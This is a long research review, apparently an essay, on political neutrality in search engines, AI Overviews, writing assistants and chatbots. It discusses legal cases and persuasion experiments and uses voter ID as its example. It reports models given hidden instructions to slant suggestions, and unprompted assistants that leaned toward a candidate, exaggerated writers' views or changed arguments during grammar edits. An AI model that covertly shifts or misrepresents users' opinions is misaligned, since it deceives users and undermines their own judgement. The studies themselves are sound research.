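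A search engine indexes far more pages than any library could hold books, so it influences readers mostly through the order of its results. Google's original method, PageRank, ranked pages by the links pointing to them and gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. Google now combines this with many other signals, including how well a page fits the meaning of the query, how reliable it seems and where the user is. People mostly click results near the top, and experiments have found that a biased order can shift the preferences of undecided voters.

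Google tests changes to its ranking partly by having thousands of contractors, called quality raters, score sample results using a long public handbook. For each result, a rater judges the quality of the page, which depends above all on whether it is trustworthy, and then how well it would meet the needs of someone who typed that query. Engineers use these scores to compare versions of the ranking system, not to move individual pages up or down. Under the handbook, raters must set aside their political views and hold pages about voting and elections to a stricter standard, because bad information on those subjects can do serious harm.

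Someone who searches for "what ID do I need to vote in Georgia" should see the state's official page at or near the top of the results. A results page that led with an out-of-date list of documents would fail the user, regardless of any political slant.

The question "Should voters have to show photo ID?" has no official answer. Raters could give a high score to a page from the Brennan Center, which opposes strict ID laws, and to one from the Heritage Foundation, which supports them. They should give a low score to a page that alleges mass impersonation without evidence. But the handbook doesn't require a list of ten links to include both organisations. If nine of the ten came from opponents of photo ID, the user would see a lopsided list even if all nine deserved their high ratings.

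Google's system for diversifying results works by site rather than by viewpoint. The top results usually include no more than two pages from any one site, so they could all come from different advocacy groups on the same side. The user's wording can skew the results further. Somebody who searches for "voter ID laws racist" will probably get pages about that accusation, because those are the relevant ones. A librarian could ask what the person wanted to know, while a conventional search engine has to infer it.

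In 2018 Donald Trump accused Google of hiding conservative news, and the company replied that "we don't bias our results toward any political ideology". Even if that is true, a results page on photo ID could lean heavily one way because the pages with the most links and best reputations do.

### Search neutrality and the courts

Foundem, a British price-comparison site, dropped sharply in Google's results in 2006. Its co-founder Adam Raff later campaigned for "search neutrality", and in a 2009 article in the *New York Times* he argued that search engines should rank by relevance and have no other editorial policy. The name echoes net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms. The law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale had already suggested, in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), that a regulator might need to examine how search engines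 rank results.

James Grimmelmann, also a law professor, examined the main versions of the idea in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) and found none that worked. A search engine can't treat all websites alike, as an internet provider can when it carries their traffic, because its purpose is to put some above others. Equal treatment would also reward whoever owned the most websites, so a group campaigning for photo ID could improve its position by spreading its material over fifty sites. Relevance can't serve as a neutral standard either, because it depends on what the user wants, and two people who type "voter ID" may want different things. Publishing the full ranking method would help spammers game it. Grimmelmann also suspected that neutrality rules would mostly protect websites that had lost their place in the rankings, and would harm the people searching.

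This is persuasive against a duty that search engines would owe to websites, but less so against a duty to users. Grimmelmann later developed something like the second duty in *Speech Engines* (2014), which compares a search engine to an adviser. An adviser is free to have opinions about what is relevant, but shouldn't pass off a list it believes to be worse as its best advice. By that test, an engine would be at fault if it secretly pushed down supporters of photo ID while believing that users wanted to read them, and no one would have to define a perfectly balanced page to establish this. The test would be difficult to apply, however, because someone would have to prove what the company believed.

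The Federal Trade Commission investigated a commercial version of the complaint, that Google demoted rival services and gave its own shopping and travel results the best positions. It closed that part of its inquiry without action in January 2013, concluding that the changes could plausibly be explained as improvements for users, even if they hurt competitors. The law student Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that the agency accepted some limited commitments from Google, such as on copying other sites' content, but declined to impose a general duty to present results neutrally. Political slant wasn't at issue, so the agency didn't rule on it.

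American courts have been even less receptive. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), an Oklahoma company that sold advertising on highly ranked websites sued Google after its own PageRank score fell. The federal trial court held that the score was an opinion about a website's significance and that the First Amendment protected it.

In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight democracy activists in New York alleged that Baidu, the Chinese search engine, kept their writing out of its results in the United States to suit the Chinese government. The judge assumed that this was true and still dismissed the case. He compared Baidu to a newspaper editor and drew on *Tornillo*, which struck down Florida's right-of-reply law. The *Baidu* decision came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. But its reasoning covers deliberate political slant, which goes well beyond what Google admits to, and would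 make a legal duty to balance search results on photo ID very hard to defend.

### Favouring your own products and favouring a side

European law restricts one kind of favouritism in rankings, which lawyers call self-preferencing. Under the Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Google's search engine since March 2024, a company that the European Commission designates as a "gatekeeper" may not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies. It must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and in March 2025 it told the company of its preliminary view that Google Search was also breaking the new rule.

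Self-preferencing and political slant can occur separately. If Google ran a tool that told voters which ID to bring and ranked it above a better one from a charity, that would be self-preferencing, even if both tools gave the same politically neutral information. If Google's results on photo ID came almost entirely from one side of the debate, they would be slanted, even though no Google product would benefit.

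Self-preferencing is also easier to prove than political slant. An investigator can identify the company's own service, find the closest rival and compare where they rank. To show political slant, the investigator would have to decide which pages count as "for" photo ID and what mix of them a fair list would contain. The ban on self-preferencing is therefore a poor precedent for a rule on viewpoints, although people sometimes call both "neutrality".

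### When the results page writes the answer

For years Google has shown an extract from a web page above the links, in the publisher's own words. In May 2024 it introduced AI Overviews, in which a language model writes the text from several sources. It has since added AI Mode, which replaces the list of results with something closer to a chat. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) describes the effect as blurring the line between finding information and generating it. Bruegel's *Antitrust issues raised by answer engines* concludes that search engines and answer engines both compete with and complement each other.

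The norms for ranking search results offer little guidance on how to write a summary. Someone who searches for "do voter ID laws reduce turnout" and gets ten links might open the 2017 paper that found a large effect, the reanalysis that disputed it, or neither. An AI Overview has to summarize the research in a sentence or two. "Studies disagree" and "most studies find little or no effect" are both defensible, but they leave readers with different impressions. Wikipedia's editors have a policy for choosing between such sentences. The handbook for Google's raters has included examples of AI Overviews since September 2025, but raters still judge mainly whether a result is useful and trustworthy.

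A composed answer can also hide a lopsided set of sources. When nine of ten links come from groups that oppose photo ID, an alert reader may notice the names. If a model condenses the same ten pages into a paragraph, the reader gets a single account, with the sources named only in small links that many people won't open. But a summary can state that in-person fraud is rare and that the evidence on turnout is unsettled, which a list of links leaves readers to work out themselves.

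Srinivasan proposes a duty of "assistant neutrality" for these products. Users could easily change which assistant their phone's button opens, and the assistant would have to disclose the sources it relied on. Rival developers would get access to search indexes on fair terms, and independent monitors would publish compliance figures. These are sensible rules for competition, and disclosing sources would help anyone checking for slant. But an answer on photo ID would fully comply even if it cited only opponents, as long as it cited them accurately.

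Language models now affect the links too. Çetin and colleagues report that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used them to describe web pages and assess their quality, and that this cut clickbait by 31 percent and raised the share of authoritative content by 18 percent. These are improvements, but a model that decides which pages are authoritative could bring its own slant into an ordinary-looking list of links. A rule that treated the summary as an assistant's output and the links as search results could miss that slant.

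Çetin and colleagues compared Copilot inside Bing, Gemini across Google's services and ChatGPT as a separate product. They found that the European rules for an AI assistant depend on the kind of product it is offered in, partly because the Digital Services Act was written with search engines and platforms in mind. A voter could read the same sentence about photo ID on a results page and in a chat app, and the two companies responsible would have different legal duties.

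## How far writing assistants shift what people write and think

A writing assistant works inside the user's own text, whereas someone reading a search result or an encyclopedia article can see that another person wrote it. If a voter begins a letter to a state senator about photo ID with "I think voters should", the software may offer to finish the sentence, and the voter may sign the result. This is co-writing, in which a model suggests or drafts text that the user accepts, edits or rejects. Some people think co-writing calls for stricter neutrality rules because it is more intimate than looking something up.

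That argument rests on three factual claims: suggestions arrive while the writer is still forming a view; they are phrased in the writer's own voice, so they don't look like somebody else's argument; and the writer treats the finished text as their own, which makes it hard to remember where an idea came from. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell who worked on several of the main experiments, described the feeling in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023): "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid." Even if all three claims are true, the effect on opinions could be tiny, so it has to be measured.

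### An assistant with an opinion about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others used an editor in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested a continuation when they paused, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

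The researchers then had 500 other people label the opinion in each sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28 percent of their sentences and bad in 38 percent. Compared with them, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Laziness explains part of this effect, since paid participants could finish sooner by pressing tab to accept the model's suggestions. The effect was largest among those who took less than 160 seconds, but it also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on a task of about five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model.

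In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 with the critical one, effects that researchers usually call small. The text itself shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, so the assistant changed what people wrote much more than what they said they thought.

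Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Only 10 percent of those who already held the view it favored thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who held the opposing view.

### Testing other issues, and testing warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci led a larger follow-up with Naaman, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing. Afterwards, those who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided.

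The researchers in the 2023 experiment did not ask for people's opinions beforehand, so they could only compare groups. In the second of the new experiments, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People's opinions moved from their starting points towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move. Votes for felons is the closest of these topics to photo ID, since both disputes are about what should stop someone from voting.

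About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards did not reduce the shift, although the researchers had expected a warning to help. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

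This weakens the case for relying on labels alone, though a labeling requirement would be the easiest rule to write. Warnings may work better in other settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested general and specific warnings about models that were trying to persuade people and found, as its title states, that the intervention helped. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning about co-writing would have to appear next to each suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it.

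### Judging ideas instead of thinking of them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how the influence works. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each session on screen so the writer could say what they had been thinking at each point.

Typically, the writer paused to think, a suggestion appeared, and they read it instead of finishing the thought. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is easier than working out what they believed. If they didn't disagree, they often kept it. Once they had reworded it or added an example from their own life, it felt like their own idea.

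One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a string of criticisms from the assistant because "they weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful suggestions and began arguing against them, but was still writing about the topics it had raised. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, though they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered.

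Suppose the person writing to the senator has no firm view on photo ID. The assistant suggests that in-person fraud is rare, then that some citizens lack the right documents, then that replacing a lost birth certificate costs money. A fair-minded writer could agree with all three and end up with a letter that opposes the requirement and would pass an accuracy check. They might have agreed just as readily that elections should have visible safeguards, but the assistant didn't suggest that.

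Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. When a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Some of the influence may run from the writer to the suggestions, because the model continues whatever is already on the page, so someone writing about bullying will get more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

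The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the original experiment assigned the assistants at random. Writers with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction and loneliness, while writers with the favourable one gave more to keeping in touch with people around the world. Writing times also fit the account from the interviews. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, presumably because reading suggestions used up much of the time they saved.

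These three studies are less independent than they look. Naaman, Jakesch and Bhat co-wrote all three, and *Reactive Writers* uses logs from the 2023 experiment.

### Does the writing matter, or just the arguments?

People might change their minds only because the assistant showed them good arguments. A slanted assistant would then affect them in much the same way as a slanted article, and co-writing itself would have no additional effect.

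Williams-Ceci's first experiment also tested whether co-writing has an effect of its own. One group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. According to Dolan, their opinions shifted less than those of the people who got the arguments through autocomplete. This is the best evidence so far of a separate effect. But the list appeared only once, before the writing started, while suggestions kept appearing and followed on from what the person had just typed. The extra shift could come from repetition, or from arguments that happened to fit what the person was writing.

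About 30 percent of the autocomplete group accepted no suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Reading the suggestions could be enough to shift opinions, or the suggestions could have changed what people typed for themselves, as one would expect from the logs in *Reactive Writers*. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started further than average from the assistant's position, and comparing them with unaided writers would understate how far they moved.

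It also matters why people's opinions shift. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Both would be effects of writing. Another possibility is that the assistant's points are the easiest to recall when people answer the survey, which could also happen to someone who had only read them.

A cleaner experiment would pair each co-writer with a reader. The reader would see the same suggestions in the same order and for the same length of time, but a side panel would present them as extracts from an article. Both would then write about the issue, and the researchers would measure their opinions before the task, immediately after it and some weeks later. If the co-writers' opinions shifted more than those of their paired readers, co-writing would have an effect beyond exposure to the arguments. If both groups shifted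 equally, exposure would be the better explanation, and the case for a special rule would need another basis, such as how many people use the same few assistants.

Researchers could test the claim that suggestions sway people more while their views are still forming by adding a group who finish a rough draft before seeing any suggestions. If the claim is right, that group's opinions should move less. Science News reports that Naaman already works this way, turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

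### What ordinary assistants do to a text

The three studies described so far used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, and the bias took some effort to maintain. Jakesch and colleagues found that when a participant argued strongly for one side, the model tended to take that side too, so they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With that instruction in place, 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. An assistant without such instructions might be more likely to reinforce a user's existing opinion than to challenge it.

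In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without adding any political bias. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each, from a list of 100. For each proposal, participants gave a rating, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote its own paragraph based on one of these three responses, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 percent of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases.

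More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. With AI help, writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. Such changes were largest when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from, but they persisted when it had the person's whole paragraph to improve.

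Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that the impressions were less accurate when AI had helped with the writing. This suggests that AI doesn't just make paragraphs clearer and so reveal strong opinions that the writers had expressed badly.

The measure of extremity counts movement away from the middle in either direction, so it doesn't show that the assistants favoured the left or the right. An assistant could make both a supporter and an opponent of photo ID seem more extreme than they are while treating the two sides alike. It would then be misrepresenting its users, and a rule that dealt only with neutrality could miss this.

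AI assistance also affects readers. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further than the human ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points for paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no significant advantage where AI had changed little. If supporters of photo ID used assistants more than opponents did, their letters might persuade more people even though the assistant had no slant.

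In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an ordinary OpenAI model however they liked. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among people who had the model write much of the text than among those without access to it. But the people who relied on the model had chosen to do so, and perhaps they had less to say on the subject in the first place.

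The two results may also be compatible. Röttger's participants had to tell the model where they stood, or at least give their reasons, before it wrote anything. When someone asks for an essay without giving an opinion, the model has to pick a position, and assistants often pick a middle one. A user who asks for "a letter about voter ID" could therefore get one milder than their own view, while a user who asks for "a letter against voter ID" could get one stronger than theirs.

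Abdulhai and colleagues also gave three newer models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The corrected version dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages". All three models moved the essays in a similar direction, which Abdulhai and colleagues describe as towards support for the cars. Of all these findings, this comes closest to showing that ordinary assistants push writers towards one side of a contested question, but the evidence for which side the models favoured consists mostly of examples, and the researchers did not measure whether any writer's opinion changed.

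### Whose words are they?

The evidence that writers treat the result as their own is stronger for some kinds of help than for others. When Röttger's participants preferred the AI paragraph, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own writing. But the heaviest users in Abdulhai's experiment found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

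*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) distinguishes between whether a text sounds like its writer and whether it reflects the writer's thoughts. Participants wrote replies to vaccine-sceptical posts. Those who had AI help found their message less authentic in tone than those who wrote alone did, but only those who co-wrote without guidance also felt that it was less true to their own thoughts. People can apparently accept an opinion as their own even when they notice that the wording doesn't sound like them.

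### Trying to correct the distortion

Most of Röttger's participants did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that did. To test whether they had failed to notice the change, the researchers showed pop-up warnings to a new group of writers. One warning said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

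Next they instructed the assistant to preserve the writer's position. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be chance. A more elaborate method reduced it from 7.4 points to 3.4. The assistant produced several versions of each paragraph, and a second model, trained on readers' earlier ratings, predicted how extreme each version and the writer's own paragraph would seem. The system then picked the version whose predicted rating was closest to that of the writer's paragraph.

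It also reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph from 58.9 to 48.8 percent, probably because the new versions seemed less clear and less confident. Readers tend to see confidence and extremity together, so it is hard to remove the extremity and keep the confidence. A developer may therefore lose users if it fixes the problem and its competitors don't.

### Firm opinions and lasting effects

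Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it, whereas many Americans have entrenched views on photo ID. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied suggestions that run against habits of thought that are hard to change. They had 414 people write short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. When the suggestions consistently made a character such as a president a woman, more people wrote the story that way, but these stories did not outnumber the stereotypical ones in any scenario. Writers also overrode suggestions that challenged a stereotype much more often than suggestions that fitted it. Single words are a weak form of influence, and a stereotype isn't a policy opinion, but the result is a reason not to assume that writers will always follow an assistant's suggestions.

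Low stakes may exaggerate the effects. Participants in the 2023 experiment earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and nobody would hold them to what they wrote. Someone who signs a letter to a senator has more reason to read it through.

The biggest gap in this evidence is how long the shift lasts. Williams-Ceci's experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the half-point shift might have faded within days. Research on chatbots offers a hint that some of it could last. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a conversation slanted in favour of social media shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and that 0.101 remained three weeks later. But their participants were paid to discuss the subject with a chatbot, so the result may not apply to people who use an assistant to write.

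Naaman points out that a small effect can still matter in a close election: "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania," he told Science News. A widely used assistant would have to lean the same way for many people on an issue that affects their vote, and the shift in their opinions would have to last until election day. Experiments on biased assistants have found that opinions can shift in the first few minutes of use. None of the experiments covered months of use with the same assistant, over which the effect might grow or writers might learn to ignore the suggestions.

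## How far conversation persuades compared with search results and articles

Slanted writing assistants, slanted lists of links and one-sided articles can all shift opinions. If people researching photo ID would reach much the same opinion with any of these tools, an assistant's persuasiveness would be no reason to hold it to a stricter rule. Only a handful of experiments have compared the tools directly. Most experiments tested one tool by itself, and their results are easy to misread when compared.

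### Biased search rankings

The usual benchmark for search is *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, a 2015 paper by the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson. It reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. More than 2,000 of the Americans used a mock search engine called Kadoodle to help them decide how to vote, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Search Engines Can Sway Undecided Voters*. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, others saw pages favouring the opponent, and a control group saw a mixture. The Americans were choosing between candidates in a past Australian election, whom few of them knew, while the Indian voters were in the middle of an election of their own.

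Biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by 20 percent or more. The bias could also be disguised so that people showed no sign of noticing it, for instance by placing a page favoring the other candidate near the top.

Three years later, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the test with 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0 percent. An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1 percent, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8 percent. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed it. Warnings helped more here than in the co-writing experiments, perhaps because someone who distrusts the top link can scroll to another. The replication supports the basic effect, though it came from the same lead researchers.

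Epstein and Robertson also worked out how close an election would have to be for rigged rankings to decide it. Suppose 80 percent of voters are online and 10 percent of those are undecided. If the rankings gave the favoured candidate 25 percent more supporters among the undecided, they could overturn a lead of up to 2 percent of the vote. This assumes that all the undecided voters see the rigged results and that nothing else they read or hear offsets the effect.

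Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, went much further, suggesting that Google had already been determining "upwards of 25 percent of the national elections in the world". The experiments can't support that claim, because the researchers rigged the rankings themselves. The results show what a search company could do if it tried, but the claim also requires evidence that Google's real rankings favoured a candidate.

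### Models with orders to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

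Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. The messages moved people about 7 points and the conversations about 10. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

This is good evidence that a long conversation persuades people more than a short text does. It doesn't show that conversation is more persuasive than an article with the same content, because the conversations took nine minutes, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, and gave people many more arguments. The amount of information seems to matter a great deal. Across the different prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked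 better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims grew. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors probably weren't what persuaded people, since a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. A voter who hears twenty figures on fraud prosecutions in nine minutes is unlikely to check them and catch the false ones.

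In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models that campaigned for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans chatted for roughly six minutes with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters who got the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who got the pro-Trump model moved a little over two points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

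Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that the persuasive effect of these conversations fell by more than half when researchers barred the model from using facts and evidence. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported their opponents, according to Nature Asia (2025). Giving a model the same instructions for both sides evidently doesn't guarantee equally accurate content.

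Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so it is hard to predict what would happen outside an experiment. Christian Hoffmann, a political communication researcher at the University of Leipzig, considers the shifts small and doubts that they amount to a real change of mind, according to heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*.

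### Comparing 39 percent with 3.9 points

The figures from the search experiments and from Lin's measure different things, so the tenfold difference between them does not mean that a biased results page is ten times as persuasive as a chatbot.

If 100 undecided voters are split evenly between Adams and Baker, and ten of Baker's supporters switch to Adams after reading something slanted, Adams's support rises by 10 percentage points, from 50 to 60. Adams's lead rises by 20 points, from zero to 60 against 40. The number of people supporting Adams rises by 20 percent, because ten is a fifth of fifty. Epstein and Robertson's 39 percent is this last kind of figure, so it would mean a rise of about 20 points in support if half the voters favoured the candidate to begin with.

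Lin's 3.9-point shift was in how strongly people preferred a candidate. If everyone's rating of Harris rose from 30 out of 100 to 34, no one's vote would change, but the same rise from 49 could change every vote.

The studies also differed in their participants and questions. Someone with no opinion about two Australian politicians can be swayed much further than an American who has been hearing about Trump for a decade. Ranking the tools requires testing them on similar people, with the same question and the same measure.

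### Slant that nobody asked for

Hackenburg and Lin each instructed their models to change people's minds, but most assistants have no such instructions. They can still influence users in two ways. An assistant may slant its answers when the user only wanted information, or it may inform the user fairly, and the user may change their mind because of what they learned. A neutrality rule most needs to prevent unrequested slant, because persuasion is acceptable when a user has asked for it, and so is a change of mind that comes from fair information.

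In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far conversation with an AI model persuades voters. They recruited 935 registered voters while Joe Biden was still a candidate in the 2024 presidential race. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. The models had no instructions to favour anyone, but their answers leaned towards Biden.

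Participants divided 100 percentage points of support between the candidates. After the conversation, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. When the researchers counted each of the same responses as a vote for the person's preferred candidate, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, and this result has drawn more attention. Compared with the people who only wrote, the models added 1.5 to 2.3 points to Biden's share.

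It's less clear that the slant caused the shift. GPT-4 leaned least towards Biden and had the largest estimated effect, although the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. But among people who began undecided, more favourable answers about Biden were associated with larger shifts. Some Trump supporters reacted against the slant and became firmer in their support for him. Potter and colleagues say they can't tell which feature of the conversations changed people's opinions, and they measured those opinions only immediately afterwards.

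Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found a similar effect on policy views. They measured models' positions on various issues and then had voters discuss an issue with one of the models. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position.

To show that slant can change people's choices, researchers have to vary the slant and keep everything else the same. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions or neither. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the veterans'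 share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

In the other task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most began by asking what the subject was, as they might have asked a search engine, and in several of the comparisons their opinions moved towards the model's bias. Just over half of those with a biased model recognised the bias. There was no sign that this protected them, though the sample was too small to rule out some protection. There was also no follow-up to see whether the shifts lasted.

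### When an assistant simply informs

The unbiased model in Fisher's experiment also changed people's opinions, shifting both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on subjects that liberals tend to support. The model may have had a slant of its own, or people may have liked those policies better once it explained them, but the size of the shift doesn't show which.

One way to judge a shift in opinion is to ask whether people would also have made it after a fair and thorough discussion. Political scientists use deliberative polls to produce such discussions. A random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, argues in small groups and questions experts from opposing sides, and the organisers measure their opinions before and after.

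In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with one of six leading models, either about proposals from four American deliberative polls or, as a control, about travel. The 65 proposals included several on how easy voting should be. The models had no instructions to persuade, and about 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as opinion had in the polls, which didn't happen among people who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects.

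This is encouraging if the briefing material in the original polls was fair. However, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together after deliberating in those polls but not after talking to a model, perhaps because each person talked to it alone and never had to answer someone who disagreed.

### Chatbots against search engines and articles

The most useful experiments are the few that assign people at random to different tools. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British adults to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19). Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used an ordinary search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost exactly the same extent.

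People's political views also shifted by about the same amount whichever tool they used. After doing research, they agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. A test of the chatbots alone would have found this leftward shift, and researchers might have attributed it to the models. The estimated difference between the tools was close to zero, but the margin of error allows for a difference about half as large as the shift.

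In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive made no difference. This seems to contradict the large effects found in the bigger study, which Hackenburg also worked on. One possible reason is that the side GPT-4o argued for was chosen at random, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. People researching facts for themselves may also be harder to sway.

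A newer experiment dealt with long-running debates such as whether students should wear uniforms. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, assigned 194 people to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or to a search engine and compared their opinions before and after:

| Change in opinion | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Strengthened | 16.3% | 17.7% |
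| Weakened | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

The last row amounts to five people against three. The sample was far too small to detect a modest difference, opinion change wasn't the main outcome, and about two thirds of the participants lived in South Africa. Still, the results show no sign of a large advantage for the chatbot, even though its users spent about eight minutes on the task and the search users about five and a half. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, similarly found no substantial difference between ChatGPT and Google in how much Americans learned about crime rates and vaccine safety or how confident they were about it.

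The closest comparison between conversation and articles comes from an experiment on election rumours. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. They used AI to prepare rebuttals to rumours about non-citizens voting and dead people on the electoral rolls, and presented the same material either as an article or in a chatbot conversation. Participants then read real articles that spread the rumours.

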